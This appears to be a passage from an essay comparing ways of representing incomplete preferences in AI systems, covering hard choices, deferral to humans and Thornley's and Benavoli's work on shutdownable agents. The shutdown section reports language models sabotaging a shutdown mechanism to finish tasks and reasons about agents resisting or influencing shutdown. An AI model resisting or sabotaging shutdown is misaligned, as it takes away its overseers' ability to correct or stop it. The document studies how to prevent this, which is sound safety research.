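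After an AI system identifies a hard choice, it still has to resolve it, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. To resolve a hard choice, an agent has to come to prefer one option by deliberating, and for a human this can mean changing what she cares about. Tossing a coin selects an option without resolving the choice. Some AI systems can adjust their own rewards, but Wang argues that they do so only within procedures that humans designed for human purposes.

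In the set representation, an agent resolves a hard choice by discarding permissible orderings until the rest agree. A program can easily do this, but it is harder to say who should decide which orderings to discard, and Wang leaves that question open. Letting the system decide might help where a human would be too slow and a coin toss seems inappropriate. It might also make the system more accountable for its choices, if machines can be accountable at all. But a system that revises its own priorities could drift away from human goals and become harder to interpret, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves.

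### Handing the choice to a human

Chang gives a more definite answer in her 2024 essay *Human in the Loop!*, which Wang discusses at length. She argues that machines that share our values and choose for us should face hard choices too, and should stop and wait for a human when they do. She regards hard choices as cases of parity, and thinks there is always something wrong with settling them arbitrarily.

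Her proposal needs a representation that can identify parity, which a single partial order can't do. A set of total orders is enough if no two options are incomparable. Otherwise the machine needs orderings that leave some pairs unranked, or it will ask people to choose between options that nobody should rank.

Wang objects that stopping for a human would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices in a single journey. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. So two designers could use the same set of orderings and find parity in the same places, but one could program the system to ask a human and the other could program it to choose at random. They therefore need a separate rule to determine who chooses when the orderings allow either option.

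Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study deferral mathematically in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their model builds on work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In it, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility. The robot can carry out a plan x, keep the status quo o, or defer to the human, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off.

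Suppose first that the human has one utility function, on which x is worth 1 and o is worth 0. If she never makes mistakes, the robot loses nothing by deferring to her. If she approves x only 80% of the time, deferring is worth 0.8, so a robot certain of her utilities acts without asking. An uncertain robot may still defer, because she might know that x is bad. In 1,000 simulated games, robots that relied on a single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while those that modelled their uncertainty sometimes did.

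Now suppose she has two utility functions and can't rank x against o. If the robot's designers force her to choose, her inconsistent answers will look like mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot certain of an averaged utility will then stop deferring to her.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the human report incomparability and to give the robot both utilities. Suppose x is worth (1, 0), o is worth (0, 1), and she keeps o unless x is better. Deferring to her is then worth (0, 1), and neither x nor o is better than that. But taking x at once is worth (1, 0), and nothing is better than that either. The partial order therefore permits the robot to defer without requiring it to. The human stays in control only because they also assume that a robot facing incomparable actions takes none of them.

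The choice rule also matters if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly approves x one time in ten, so that deferring is worth (0.1, 0.9). Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is at least as good as this on both utilities, so deferring is still maximal. Benavoli and colleagues, however, state that deferring is always dominated when the human errs and the robot is certain of her utilities. Deferring isn't best on either utility, so it isn't weakly optimal unless the set includes their equal average, on which all three actions tie. A developer who wants the robot to keep consulting fallible people therefore has a reason to use the partial order here.

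### Shutdown by gaps or by priority

Some designers want an AI system to leave options unranked regardless of its users' values, partly out of concern that it might resist being shut down. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Thornley's theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains why this is hard to prevent. It concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, and it assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause it. An agent that cares about getting things done will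 often have one of these preferences.

Thornley's solution is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can then prefer making ten cups of coffee in an hour to making five, but it has no preference between working for one hour and working for two. This lack of preference has to be a gap rather than a tie. If the agent were indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, one more cup in the second hour would make it prefer the long one, which would give it a reason to resist being shut down.

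A single partial order represents this well, with a separate ranking for each length and no comparisons between lengths. The same partial order is the intersection of two total orders that agree on the ranking within each length, where one places every longer trajectory above every shorter one and the other does the reverse. But an agent that follows the first total order will resist shutdown, and one that follows the second will seek it. Picking one ordering and keeping it protects an agent from money pumps, but here it would defeat the purpose of the design. Every permissible ordering has to leave trajectories of different lengths unranked relative to each other, which makes them incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense.

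Even this isn't enough when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 whether it runs for a short or a long time, and it can give up 1 to cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. This trade has higher expected utility if the utility function adds a large bonus for long trajectories, but lower if it adds a large bonus for short ones. If the agent compares lotteries by unanimity among all functions that respect its partial order, it has no preference between making the trade and refusing it, so it may make the trade. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley therefore combines preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths with further conditions, and derives an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. This agent refuses the trade because it would end up with 9 instead of 10 at either length.

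Developers need not train such an agent on a partial order, because a scalar training signal can produce behaviour that fits incomplete preferences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds with a numerical reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents learned to do well at each length and to choose between lengths at random. An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so random choice alone doesn't show a gap, and the small-improvement test matters here too.

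Benavoli and colleagues solve their version of the problem without gaps in the robot's ranking. They require the robot to obey the human's instruction about shutdown and to judge its task in the same way whatever the instruction is. One way is to give obedience a bonus on top of the task's value. But the bonus has to exceed the most the robot could gain by disobeying, which grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the robot would be useless. They therefore recommend a lexicographic ranking, which compares actions by obedience first and uses the task's value only to break ties.

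This ranking is complete even though it uses two numbers. The first number always takes priority, so every pair of actions is ranked or tied. The shutdown problem by itself therefore doesn't prove that an AI system needs incomplete preferences.

The two proposals also address different risks. Benavoli and colleagues take the human's instruction as given, so their ranking stops the robot from disobeying it. If the robot could influence the instruction beforehand, it could obey whichever instruction she gave, so it would choose between them by the value of its task. It might then try to talk her out of shutting it down, which is the kind of interference that Thornley's gaps are meant to prevent. Absolute priorities also work badly under uncertainty. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli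 and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe state in advance.

### Comparing the representations by use

| Use | Scalar reward | Single partial order | Set of total orders | Set of orderings with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on agreed losses | only if the reward keeps every agreed comparison | yes | yes | yes |
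| Generalising to new cases | scores any option with known features | only by transitivity | carries over links between gaps | carries over links where the orderings rank the options |
| Deferring to a human | no signal without a measure of uncertainty | shows which pairs are open | also shows which answers would settle several pairs | also shows which pairs not to ask about |
| Refusing to rank | no | yes, but parity looks the same | no | yes |

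Links between gaps are most useful in the second row. Suppose the flat-hunter tells an AI assistant that she has decided she prefers a to b. If the assistant has the set {abcd, badc}, it can discard badc and infer that she prefers c to d. If it has only the partial order, it can add a > b but can't infer anything about c and d, so it has to ask a second question. But if she actually permits all four linear extensions, the inference from the set is unjustified, and the assistant with two orderings will confidently recommend flats that she might not choose.

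A reward function can score a new flat from its condition, noise and location, but a list of comparisons contains nothing about that flat. Developers can extend a partial order to new flats by checking whether several utility functions agree, but then they are using a set of utility functions, and the partial order is only a summary of that set.

### The best case for each

The partial order is most attractive when people are confident about a few comparisons and have no defensible view about the rest. Developers who use it don't have to specify how the unresolved comparisons are related. It works best as a limit on another process, such as a rule that the system may change a default only when the change is better on every permissible ordering. It also suits Thornley's agents, which should have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

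A set of total orders is better when each ordering belongs to a real person, or when someone can explain why certain rankings go together. A council whose members disagree about parks can see which plan each member favours, and a user's answer to one question can settle many others. If the orderings have justified weights, the system can also distinguish near-unanimity from an even split. These advantages depend on leaving out orderings that nobody could reasonably hold, since a system that looks for weakly optimal options may act on any ordering in the set.

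Orderings with gaps are needed when a system should be free to choose between some options but should not rank others. A hospital's planning system might be allowed to favour either of two equally defensible clinic layouts, but forbidden to weigh a patient's refusal of treatment against a shorter waiting list. A single partial order would show the same gap in both cases. The drawback is that someone has to specify which rankings are permissible and which options should not be ranked, and people's ordinary choices reveal little about either.

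Developers already know how to train and optimise a scalar reward. It also covers new cases, always gives the system an answer, and suits decisions too fast for a human to review. If the reward corresponds to a permissible ordering, the system's choices are permissible too, and there is little reason to require more in a low-stakes choice, such as one between two good holidays. Developers can also use a scalar reward to choose among plans that have passed a partial order's veto. In the council's case, the veto would stop the system from wasting money, but the system would still send all $10 million to parks because the reward slightly favours them.
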